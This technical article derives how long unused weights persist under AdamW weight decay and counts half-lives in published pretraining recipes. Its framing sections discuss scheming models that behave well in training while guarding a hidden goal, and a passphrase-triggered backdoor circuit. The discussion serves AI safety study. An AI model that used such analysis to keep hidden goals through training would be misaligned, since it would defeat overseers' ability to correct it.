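# How long unused weights survive under AdamW weight decay

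## Weight decay, unused weights and why their lifetime matters

Weight decay shrinks a neural network's weights by a small fraction at every update during training. Developers of large language models usually apply it through AdamW, an optimizer (the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights). The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many modern frameworks. AdamW shrinks every weight to which developers apply decay, whether or not that weight matters to the model's behavior. The training data keep pushing most weights back toward useful values, but a weight that the data never affect shrinks toward zero. Simple arithmetic gives a first approximation of how long such a weight lasts. Its lifetime bears on the AI safety question of whether a model can carry a goal through training if the goal never shows in its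 behavior there.

### Weights, gradients and steps

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts, and there are often billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model does. In next-token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. If the model raises the probability it gives the right token from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.11.

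The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 2, and the optimizer should lower the weight. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every update would take far too much computation, so the optimizer makes each update, called a step, using a sample of the data called a batch. Since every batch is a different sample, the gradient for a given weight fluctuates from step to step even when the weight barely changes.

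Weight decay acts once per step, however many tokens the step consumes, so how much an unused weight decays depends on the number of steps rather than the number of tokens. With large batches, even a long training run can have relatively few steps. Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, adapted an open Nvidia model to eight Indian languages with batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or nearly 17 million tokens per step. Their broad training stage consumed 974.5 billion tokens, which at that batch size is about 58,000 steps.

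Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, usually in a single pass. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, typically a much smaller and narrower set. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that different teams often handle pretraining and the later stages, and that developers tend to choose pretraining settings, including weight decay, without regard to those later stages.

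### What AdamW does at each step

AdamW makes two changes to a weight at every step, and they have little to do with each other.

The first is the gradient update, which AdamW inherits from an older optimizer, Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This removes the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and a weight whose gradient is always 10 both move by about the learning rate, η, at each step. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) shows that the learning rate is a rough upper bound on the step size. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less, because its gradients nearly cancel in the running average while their squares do not. In the long, narrow valley that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses as an example, plain gradient descent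 bounces between the steep walls and hardly advances along the floor, while Adam rescales the two directions separately and makes progress in both. If a weight's gradient is zero at every step, this part of the update does not move it.

The second change is the decay. AdamW subtracts from each weight a small fraction of its own value, which in the common convention is the learning rate η times the decay coefficient λ. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.00004, so a weight of 0.5 loses 0.00002 in one step. The gradient update can move the same weight by up to about 0.0004, enough to reverse twenty steps of decay. A weight that helps fit the training data therefore survives easily. It has a supporting gradient, meaning a gradient that on average pushes the weight back toward its present value when decay shrinks it.

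*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated weight decay from Adam's gradient step. Earlier software added a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient, like the rest of the gradient, by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients, so weights with large gradients shrank less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the shrinkage outside the division, so all weights decay at the same relative rate. They wanted to improve image classifiers and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error.

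The change had a large effect on weights with no gradient of their own. Under the old scheme, the penalty would be the only gradient such a weight received, and Adam would scale it up to a step of nearly full size. A weight of 0.02 would then shrink almost to zero within a few hundred steps at the learning rate above. AdamW instead shrinks unused weights slowly and in proportion to their size, which makes their lifetime an interesting quantity.

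### Why developers still use weight decay

Weight decay was originally meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Small weights were supposed to keep the model simple. This reason has little force in pretraining, where the model sees most of its text once and has few chances to memorize it.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a small language model of 124 million weights for 50,000 steps with and without decay. Even without decay, the model performed almost equally well on seen and unseen text, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. Yet the runs with λ at 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the run without decay. They suggest that decay keeps the weights small, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally more, as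 a higher learning rate would. To check this, they trained a model without decay on a learning-rate schedule built to reproduce that effect, and its whole loss curve matched that of the run with decay.

The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is standard for large models, the runs without decay broke down partway through. In a further test at a higher learning rate and a longer context, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, and decay prevented this. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which is a strong claim to base on small experiments, as they partly concede. Han and colleagues, who pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights, found that decay did reduce overfitting somewhat. They also found that models pretrained with more decay than usual learned new tasks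 better in fine-tuning, in some cases despite a worse pretraining loss.

Developers choose λ for its effect on the loss curve and the stability of the run, so its effect on unused weights is a by-product. Han and colleagues describe 0.1 as a kind of default in language-model pretraining, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same typical value, but *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as the common setting in deep learning generally. At the same learning rate, an unused weight lasts ten times as long with a λ of 0.01 as with 0.1.

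### Weights that the data never touch

An unused weight is one with no supporting gradient on the training data, because changing it does not change the training loss. The clearest example is the input embedding of a token that never appears. A language model looks up each input token in a table that holds one row of weights, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. Developers fix the vocabulary before pretraining, and it may contain tokens that the pretraining text never uses, such as fragments of rare scripts or tags reserved for chat formats. No batch looks up the rows for these tokens, so their gradient is exactly zero at every step and only weight decay changes them.

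Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, looked for these rows in 291 published model repositories. In OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training corpus is public, they found 251 rows that had shrunk almost to nothing. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in their 364-million-token sample of that corpus. All but one of the rows had a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², while the rows of tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

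The output table, which a model uses to compute the probability of each possible next token, is an exception. Each prediction in training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so every row of the table receives a gradient at each step. Training can therefore maintain a token's output weights even if the token never appears in the data. Some models use one table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues found usable tokens with near-zero input rows in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables, and in none of the 101 models with a shared one.

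A token's absence from the training data doesn't guarantee that its embedding decays, because developers can exempt embeddings from weight decay, as OLMo 2's developers did. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid text. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examines the embeddings of single-byte tokens in four models and finds that, among the bytes outside plain English text, exactly those 13 have rows far smaller than the trained ones. Small rows aren't necessarily near zero, however. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the four models, rows that had never been trained had a length of about 0.23, compared with a median of 1.07 for bytes that can occur in valid text. The lifetime estimate applies only to weights that the optimizer decays, which one has to check in the training recipe.

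Benki and colleagues had the opposite problem. They had added 32,000 tokens to their model's vocabulary and wanted to train only the new rows, so they set the gradients of the old rows to zero. AdamW's weight decay still shrank the old rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal throughout, but the model's scores on English tests fell to near-random levels. It is less clear whether the shrinkage caused this collapse, because they made several changes in sequence while debugging, and the scores recovered fully only in a later run that also included English text.

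The second kind of example, an unused circuit, is less tidy but matters more. A circuit is a set of weights that together compute one identifiable function. Suppose a model contains a circuit that recognizes a passphrase and then switches the model to a different style of answer, but the passphrase never occurs in the training data. In the simplest version, the circuit is a single unit that adds up its inputs and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold. On every training text, the sum stays below the threshold. Slightly changing the weights leading out of the unit has no effect because they multiply zero. Slightly changing the weights leading into it has no effect either, as long as the sum remains below the threshold. All of these gradients are therefore exactly zero, and weight decay shrinks the circuit's weights just as it shrinks the embedding of an absent token.

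Real circuits are rarely this isolated. Ordinary text may partly activate them, and they share weights with circuits that the model needs all the time, so "unused" is a limiting case that real weights approach to different degrees. Whether a weight is unused also depends on the current training data. A weight that helps the model read Telugu has a supporting gradient in pretraining if the corpus contains Telugu, but may have none during reinforcement learning on programming tasks in English.

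### A goal that makes no difference in training

Whether a goal survives matters more than whether a circuit for an odd passphrase does. A training-gamer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to serve some further goal. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report did much to establish the vocabulary, also applies the term to models that want reward for its own sake.) The goal-guarding hypothesis is the claim that a training-gamer's good behavior preserves its goal, because the model already does what earns reward and so training puts no pressure on its goal to change.

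*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports a doubt about this that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A model that behaves well because it hopes to make paperclips later would behave just as well if it hoped to make staples. Once a model has adopted this strategy, the content of its goal no longer affects its performance, so the reward doesn't hold that content in place. Carlsmith writes that the content might then "float around", or that other pressures in training, such as regularization, might move it.

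Weight decay is the most concrete pressure of that kind because its direction and rate are both known. It pulls weights toward zero, which suggests that it would weaken a goal rather than replace it with another. A model might behave well in training for the sake of a hidden goal. Whether the optimizer would erase that goal while the behavior stays the same depends largely on whether the weights that hold it are really unused, and they may not be, since the goal motivates the good behavior. Even if they are entirely unused, erasing them takes time, and the training run may end first.

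An unused weight halves about every 0.69/(ηλ) steps. We first derive this estimate, then count how many half-lives fit into pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Weak or rare gradients lengthen a weight's life, and a circuit's output does not shrink in proportion to its weights, especially in networks with normalization layers. We correct the count for both effects before comparing it with experiments and returning to the hidden goal.

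## Deriving the half-life from the AdamW update

At step t, AdamW computes a weight's new value from its old one:

wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ mₜ / (√vₜ + δ)

The first term is the decay and the second is the gradient update. The learning rate carries a subscript because it usually changes over a run. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, write the update in this form, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* implements it that way. (PyTorch is the most common software library for training neural networks.) The running averages follow these rules, where gₜ is the weight's gradient at step t:

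mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999, so m depends mainly on roughly the last ten gradients and v on roughly the last thousand. The constant δ, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this makes no difference to an unused weight.

### Setting the gradient to zero

If a weight's gradient is zero at every step, both averages stay at zero, and the gradient update is 0/(0 + δ), which is zero. Only the decay remains. Each step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one, and after n steps

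wₙ = w₀ (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) ⋯ (1 − ηₙλ)

For a small number x, 1 − x is almost equal to e⁻ˣ, which turns the product into a sum in the exponent:

wₙ ≈ w₀ e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + ⋯ + ηₙ))

The approximation is excellent at realistic settings. With ηλ = 0.00003, it changes the exponent by about 0.0015%.

With a constant learning rate, the exponent is −ηλn. The weight falls to 1/e of its starting size, or about 37%, after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the time constant. It falls to half when ηλn equals ln 2, or about 0.693, so the half-life is 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight, the time constant is 33,333 steps, and the half-life is about 23,100 steps. The weight is down to 5% of its starting size after 100,000 steps and 1% after about 153,500.

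The half-life does not depend on a weight's starting size. A weight of 1 and a weight of 0.001 both halve in 23,100 steps, so unused weights keep their relative sizes as they shrink. For example, the embedding of an absent token keeps its direction while its length goes to zero.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, use the same product to study how language models forget test questions that leaked into their training data. They show that decay reduces an old contribution to a fraction f of its size, or less, within ln(1/f) / (λ × average learning rate) steps. Decay to one percent takes 4.6 time constants, and decay to one millionth takes 13.8.

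### When the learning rate changes

Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero to a peak during a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of the run. The exponent contains only the sum of the learning rates, so their order does not affect how much of a weight survives if it is unused throughout. The summed decay equals λ times the average learning rate times the number of steps, and the surviving fraction is e raised to minus that number.

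On a constant schedule, the average learning rate is the peak rate. On a schedule that falls linearly to zero, it is half the peak. A cosine schedule that falls to zero also averages half the peak, because its slow start and slow end are symmetric. If either schedule stops at a fraction f of the peak instead of zero, the average is (1 + f)/2 times the peak, or 0.55 times the peak when the final rate is a tenth of it. A linear warm-up is equivalent to half as many steps at the peak rate, and the difference is negligible in a long run.

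For a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, ignoring the warm-up, this gives:

| Schedule | Average learning rate | Summed decay | Half-lives | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0003 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5% |
| Linear or cosine, to a tenth of the peak | 0.000165 | 1.65 | 2.4 | 19% |
| Linear or cosine, to zero | 0.00015 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 22% |

Using the peak learning rate in the half-life formula therefore overstates the decay exponent by nearly a factor of two and, in this example, understates the surviving fraction by a factor of about four.

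Linear and cosine schedules that fall to zero give different results when a weight loses its supporting gradient partway through a run. Suppose this happens at the midpoint. The second half of the run contains 25% of the summed decay under the linear schedule and only 18% under the cosine, so in the example 69% of the weight would survive under the linear schedule and 76% under the cosine. Because decay weakens as the learning rate falls, a weight that loses its gradient late in a run barely shrinks before the run ends.

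OLMoE-1B-7B provides a check on the formula because tokens absent from its training data left 251 tiny embedding rows. Its peak learning rate was 0.0004 and λ was 0.1, and Liu and colleagues calculate a summed decay of 26 to 27 over its full schedule. The lengths of all but one of those rows correspond to a summed decay of about 26.3, or 38 half-lives. This agrees closely with the prediction, which uses nothing from the data except the absence of the tokens. Liu and colleagues also calculate that a peak rate of 0.0012 would shrink such rows to about 10⁻³⁵, since tripling the learning rate triples the summed decay and therefore cubes the surviving fraction.

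The formula can also be used to calculate the half-life from observed shrinkage. Benki and colleagues tried to freeze the old embedding rows, but the rows shrank by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The summed decay was therefore ln(1/0.96), or 0.041, which gives an average ηλ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a half-life of about 136,000 steps.

### Weights as a moving average of past updates

Wang and Aitchison read the same update in another way, which makes the time constant more intuitive. Write τ for 1/(ηλ). The update then becomes

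wₜ = (1 − 1/τ) wₜ₋₁ + (1/τ) qₜ, where qₜ = −(1/λ) mₜ / (√vₜ + δ)

This is the standard rule for an exponential moving average, in which each step keeps nearly all of the old average and mixes in a small share of a new entry. Here the weight is the average, and the entries are AdamW's gradient updates, rescaled by 1/λ. The time constant τ sets how many steps an update continues to affect the weight. An update made τ steps ago counts 37% as much as the newest one, and an update made 3τ steps ago counts 5% as much.

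An unused weight here is one whose new updates are all zero. After several time constants, even a heavily used weight directly retains almost nothing of its original value or early updates. It keeps its size only because the training data keep producing new updates in the same direction. The ratio of m to √v rarely exceeds 1, so a weight's size rarely exceeds 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 0.1. Most weights are far smaller because their updates push in both directions and largely cancel.

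Bordt and colleagues write out the version for a changing learning rate. The final weight is the initial weight, shrunk by all the decay in the run, plus every gradient update, each shrunk by the decay that came after it. They caution that an old update may have affected the gradients that followed, so its influence can outlast its direct contribution. For example, if an early batch teaches the model a circuit that it then uses on every text, later updates will rebuild the circuit as decay shrinks the original contribution.

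Wang and Aitchison, looking for a rule for choosing λ, found that the best λ fell as the dataset grew, but the best memory length, counted in passes through the data, hardly changed. They trained image classifiers on sets of 80,000 to 1.28 million small images, and a language model of 124 million weights on a quarter, a half and all of a public web-text dataset, in about four passes. Loshchilov and Hutter had noticed earlier that longer runs favor weaker decay. If developers generally tuned λ this way, the number of half-lives in one pass through the data would stay roughly constant, however long the pass. But the evidence for language models is thin, because the model was small and each setting had a single run. Many developers also keep a default λ instead of tuning it. Wang and Aitchison calculate the memory length from the initial learning rate. With a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth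 of its peak, the time constant at the average learning rate is about 1.8 times as long.

The derivation so far assumes that a weight never received a gradient. When a weight falls out of use after training has updated it, its running average m is not yet zero when its gradients stop. Adam's stored averages can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*

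Leftover momentum has only a small effect on the weight. With β₁ = 0.9, m shrinks by a tenth at every step, while √v hardly changes. The leftover updates form a geometric series that adds up to about 9η times the ratio of m to √v when the gradients stopped. (With β₂ at 0.95, a common choice for language models, the total is about 12η.) At η = 0.0003, even a ratio of 1 moves the weight by only 0.0027, almost all of it within 100 steps. The effect is typically smaller still. If gradients and decay had held the weight in balance, the average push at each step was just large enough to undo one step of decay, so the leftover momentum delays the decline by about nine steps, compared with a half-life of 23,100.

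### An L2 penalty inside Adam

AdamW replaced the L2 penalty, which adds a term λw²/2 to the loss for every weight w. The gradient of this term is λw, and PyTorch's version of Kingma and Ba's Adam adds it to the gradient of the loss before updating the running averages.

For an exactly unused weight, λw is the whole gradient. The running average m is then about λw and √v is about λ|w|, so λ cancels in their ratio, which is about 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The weight therefore moves toward zero by about η at each step, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which concerns forgetting in output embeddings, notes, however, that the steps become smaller once the gradient is so small that δ dominates the denominator. With λ = 0.1, that happens only when the weight is down to about 10⁻⁷ and little is left to remove.

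Under this scheme, an unused weight therefore lasts roughly |w|/η steps, or about 1,700 steps for a weight of 0.5 at η = 0.0003. The true figure is somewhat higher because v still includes the larger penalties from earlier steps, which makes later steps smaller than η. Weights shrink by a fixed amount per step rather than a fixed percentage, so small weights vanish first.

When Adam is used with an L2 penalty, a weight's past gradients affect how fast it shrinks. If a weight used to receive gradients 100 times as large as its penalty, those gradients still contribute to v after they stop, and Adam divides the penalty by roughly their size. With β₂ = 0.999, their contribution to v takes about 9,200 steps to fall to the size of the squared penalty, and the weight shrinks slowly until then. AdamW's decay doesn't pass through v, so past gradients have no effect on the half-life.

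Loshchilov and Hutter prove that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent in plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients, if the penalty coefficient is adjusted for the learning rate. They also prove that no penalty coefficient can reproduce weight decay when an optimizer rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. A half-life common to all unused weights therefore depends on AdamW's separate decay term.

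The L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are easy to confuse when reading a training configuration because PyTorch calls the setting `weight_decay` in both Adam and AdamW. In Adam it applies an L2 penalty unless the user also turns on `decoupled_weight_decay`, while in AdamW it always applies decoupled decay.

### What λ means in different libraries

The same λ can produce very different rates of decay in different implementations of AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter split the learning rate into a fixed base rate and a schedule multiplier, which might start at 1 and fall to 0. In their version, an unused weight shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to λ times the multiplier alone. PyTorch and Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, instead multiply λ by the full learning rate. Optax's documentation notes this difference from the original paper.

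Some software, such as MosaicML's Composer, keeps the original convention. *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* defines an optimizer in which λ follows the learning rate's schedule but not its size, and advises users to choose much smaller values than they would in PyTorch, because a λ of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every unused weight at each step and give a half-life of under seven steps. To match the worked example, λ would have to be 0.00003. Under this convention, the half-life at the peak of the schedule is 0.693/λ, and the schedule averages above apply to λ instead of the learning rate.

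The default λ is 0.01 in PyTorch and 0.0001 in Optax. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight has a half-life of about 231,000 steps with PyTorch's default and 23 million with Optax's. With Optax's default, unused weights would hardly decay in a run of ordinary length.

The convention also determines how tuning the learning rate affects the half-life. Schaipp (2024), in *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW*, compared the two versions on a small regression problem with synthetic data. In the original version, the best λ was nearly independent of the learning rate. In PyTorch's version, the best λ fell as the learning rate rose. Schaipp recommends halving λ when doubling the learning rate, which would leave the half-life unchanged. He suspects that most people instead hold λ fixed while they try different learning rates, in which case each doubling of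 the learning rate halves the half-life of unused weights.

### Parameters that do not decay

The published λ often applies to only some of a model's parameters. Developers commonly exempt biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) and normalization gains (factors that rescale each component of a normalized vector). Wang and Aitchison, for instance, used no decay on normalization layers in any of their experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, standard training code applies decay to every two-dimensional matrix. This includes embedding tables but not biases and gains, which are one-dimensional.

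OLMo 2's developers exempted embeddings from weight decay because decay made the embeddings small overall, and small embeddings enlarge the gradients in a model's early layers. Their reason was unrelated to unused tokens. Optax accepts a mask that marks which parameters to decay, and PyTorch lets users put parameters into groups with a different λ for each. If a report gives λ = 0.1 without saying which parameters it applies to, readers can't tell which weights have a half-life.

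Freezing a parameter can also stop its decay, depending on how the developer does it. PyTorch's documentation for Adam warns that a zero gradient and a missing gradient have different effects. If a parameter has no gradient, as when a developer switches off training for an entire layer, the optimizer skips it and the weight doesn't decay. If the gradient is zero, the optimizer performs a normal step and the weight shrinks. PyTorch treats an embedding table as a single parameter, so it cannot skip some rows while it trains others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which appears to describe the same failure as Benki and colleagues, reports that the developers fixed it by copying the old rows before every step, restoring them immediately afterward and checking that every bit matched.

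Parameters that are frozen or exempt from weight decay have no half-life. An exempt bias in an unused circuit gets no gradient and no decay, so it keeps its value however long training runs, while the decayed weights around it shrink toward zero.

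## Counting half-lives in pretraining

The number of half-lives in a run is its summed decay divided by ln 2. The calculation needs the learning-rate schedule, λ, the number of training tokens and the batch size, and developers of open models often publish all of these. At the usual λ of 0.1, the runs compared below range from less than 0.5 to 38 half-lives.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the full training recipe for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million tokens, which took about 447,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps and held constant until the model had seen 28 trillion tokens. It then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak by 40 trillion tokens and stayed there until the end.

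The first phase is equivalent to about 277,000 steps at the peak learning rate, counting each warm-up step as half. The cosine phase has 119,000 steps at an average of 0.55 times the peak rate, equivalent to 66,000 peak-rate steps, and the last phase adds the equivalent of 5,000. An unused weight therefore decays as much as it would in 348,000 steps at the peak rate. With λ = 0.1, the summed decay is 9.0, or 13 half-lives, which leaves about 1/8,500 of the weight.

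DeepSeek trained much of this model with Muon, a newer optimizer that takes the running average of each weight matrix's gradients and rescales it to have about the same strength in every direction. DeepSeek then scales these updates so that it can reuse a learning rate suited to AdamW. The half-life formula still applies if Muon's decay multiplies λ by the learning rate, as PyTorch's AdamW does.

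Under AdamW, a weight with zero gradient changes only through weight decay, but under Muon this is reliably true only if the weight's entire row or column in the matrix has zero gradients. A unit that never activates meets this condition, because its incoming weights fill one row and its outgoing weights fill one column. An unused weight whose row and column both contain nonzero gradients has no simple half-life, because Muon's rescaling mixes in gradients from the rest of the matrix and keeps moving the weight.

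### Published recipes compared

The same calculation works for other models:

| Model | Peak η | Schedule after warm-up | λ | Steps | Half-life at peak η (steps) | Summed decay | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0004 | Cosine to a tenth | 0.1 | 1,220,000 | 17,300 | 26–27 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Muon) | 0.00026 | Constant, then cosine to a tenth | 0.1 | 447,000 | 26,700 | 9.0 | 13 |
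| Llama 3 405B | 0.00008 | Cosine to a hundredth | 0.1 (assumed) | 1,200,000 | 86,600 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00022 | Constant, then cosine to a tenth | 0.1 | 243,000 | 31,500 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 210 billion tokens | 0.0004 | Constant, then to zero | 0.1 | 100,000 | 17,300 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 4B, 80 billion tokens | 0.00015 | Cosine to a tenth | 0.1 | 38,100 | 46,200 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

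Bordt and colleagues assumed the λ for Meta's Llama 3 405B in their calculation. The step count for DeepSeek-V3 is approximate because DeepSeek raised the batch size gradually over the first 469 billion tokens. The last two rows are models that Han and colleagues trained for their experiments, using the OLMo 2 and Llama 2 designs but much less data than the released models. For the OLMo 2 run, we assume that the final drop in learning rate took the last tenth of training.

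Batch size explains much of the spread. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on almost nine times as many tokens as OLMoE, but in little more than a third as many steps. OLMoE's batches held about 4.2 million tokens, so at the peak learning rate an unused weight halved every 73 billion tokens, compared with every 2.7 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If OLMoE's developers had used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's batch size and changed nothing else, their run would have lasted 51,000 steps, or 1.6 half-lives, and each unused weight would have kept about a third of its value.

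Batch sizes have been growing. DeepSeek-V3 used up to 63 million tokens per step, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports maximums of 75.5 million and 94.4 million for its two models. Larger batches let a developer spread each step over more processors and finish the run sooner. They also make unused weights last for more tokens, unless the developer raises the learning rate or λ to compensate.

The learning rate accounts for the difference between OLMoE and Llama 3 405B. Their runs had nearly the same number of steps, but Llama's peak rate was a fifth of OLMoE's and fell further by the end. Large models generally need lower learning rates, so if λ stays at 0.1, their unused weights tend to last for more steps than those in small models.

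OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these settings for their leading closed models, so outsiders can't calculate how many half-lives those runs contain. Among the open recipes in the table, the three largest runs contain between 6.5 and 13 half-lives, enough to shrink a weight that was unused from the start to about 1% of its initial size or less.

### When a structure falls out of use

A half-life count for the whole run applies to weights that never had a supporting gradient. A circuit needs gradients to form, so an unused circuit must have fallen out of use later. The developer may have changed the mix of training data, for example, or the model may have learned a better circuit for the same job. Only decay after that point shrinks the old circuit.

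Llama 3 405B's learning rate fell from 0.00008 to 0.0000008 along a cosine, so most of the weight decay came early. The summed decay over the whole run is 4.8, of which the second half contributes 0.91 and the last tenth 0.017. A structure that formed at the midpoint and had no supporting gradient afterward would keep about 40% of its size. One that formed at the start of the last tenth would keep about 98%. Anything that fell out of use later than about 55% of the way through the run would not complete one half-life before training ended.

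The following table compares this run with two others. It gives the fraction of a weight's size that remains at the end of training:

| Point at which the weight loses its supporting gradient | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.8% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| One quarter | 8% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| Midpoint | 40% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Three quarters | 87% | 56% | 17% |
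| Nine tenths | 98% | 89% | About 60% |

DeepSeek held the learning rate at its peak for 62% of the run, so the rate had not begun to fall by the midpoint. This is why weights that go unused from the midpoint on shrink to 4% of their size by the end of DeepSeek's run, but only to 40% in Llama 3. Even in OLMoE, whose run spans 38 half-lives, a weight that goes unused in the last tenth keeps more than half its size.

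Bordt and colleagues plotted such curves for three runs, with one curve for each tenth of training. Each curve shows how much of an update made at that point is still directly present in the weights at each later step. In their own 124-million-weight model, even the random starting weights still contributed noticeably at the end. In OLMo-7B, an earlier OLMo model, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing. In Llama 3 405B, this was true of only the first 10%. Under the schedule in the table, an update made a tenth of the way through the Llama run keeps about 2% of its size, which confirms this last result.

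From these curves they conclude that both large models have probably forgotten the data from those early stretches. They call this analysis heuristic because they could test forgetting directly only in smaller runs. It also assumes that a model forgets its training examples at least as fast as the updates decay. The assumption isn't needed for a weight with no gradient, because the weight's size follows the curve exactly.

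### How much decay a well-tuned run contains

All the recipes in the table use or assume λ = 0.1, a value chosen more from habit than from measurement. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) searched for the λ that gives the lowest loss. They trained about 400 language models with between 111 million and 3.3 billion weights, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight, a ratio researchers call tokens per parameter. A ratio of about 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, but developers often use a much higher one because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

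For most combinations of model size, data and batch size, they tried values of λ a factor of two apart. They converted each λ into a time constant τ at the peak learning rate and divided it by the number of steps, n. For each model size and amount of data, they then fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point. With R for tokens per parameter, the best values closely follow a power law:

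τ/n = 1.084 × R^(−0.527)

The law also predicted the best settings well for several runs left out of the fit, including one that used about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest run in the study.

Inverting the formula gives the number of time constants in a well-tuned run, n/τ. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is 4.5, and at 200 it is 15. But these figures assume the peak learning rate throughout. Bergsma and colleagues raised the rate linearly over the first tenth of the run and then lowered it linearly to zero, so the average was half the peak. Halving the figures gives the summed decay:

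| Tokens per parameter | Time constants at peak η | Summed decay | Half-lives | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 200 | 15 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 0.05% |

When the amount of data grows tenfold at a fixed model size, the best half-life, measured in tokens, grows only about threefold. A well-tuned long run therefore spans about three times as many half-lives as a well-tuned short one, and erases unused weights far more thoroughly. Wang and Aitchison's results implied that the number of half-lives stays nearly constant, but their runs, unlike most pretraining, made several passes over the same data.

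The law depends on model size only through the number of tokens per parameter. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) builds on this and reports that the normalized loss curves of small and large models nearly coincide if the models have the same tokens per parameter, τ/n and learning-rate schedule shape. Every model in a family trained this way would go through the same number of half-lives, so a small one could stand in for a large one in experiments on unused weights.

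Batch size also stops affecting the half-life in tokens if developers tune λ. In a 610-million-weight model, Bergsma and colleagues found that the best τ/n stayed about the same for batches from 63 to 2,016 sequences. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, so the best λ doubles and the half-life in tokens stays the same. This does not hold for very large batches, where additional data in each batch adds less new information. Below that size, unused weights last longer with larger batches only because developers leave λ at 0.1.

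Two comparisons suggest that the law is roughly right for other recipes. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. For that ratio, the law gives 6.3 time constants at the peak rate, and the run contained 9.6 if λ was 0.1. Han and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss in each of four models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Their best values correspond to 1.2, 1.9, 3.4 and 5.7 time constants at the peak rate, compared with the law's 4.5. They tried only a few values for some models, and their schedules differed from those in *Power Lines*, so agreement within a factor of four is about as much as one could expect.

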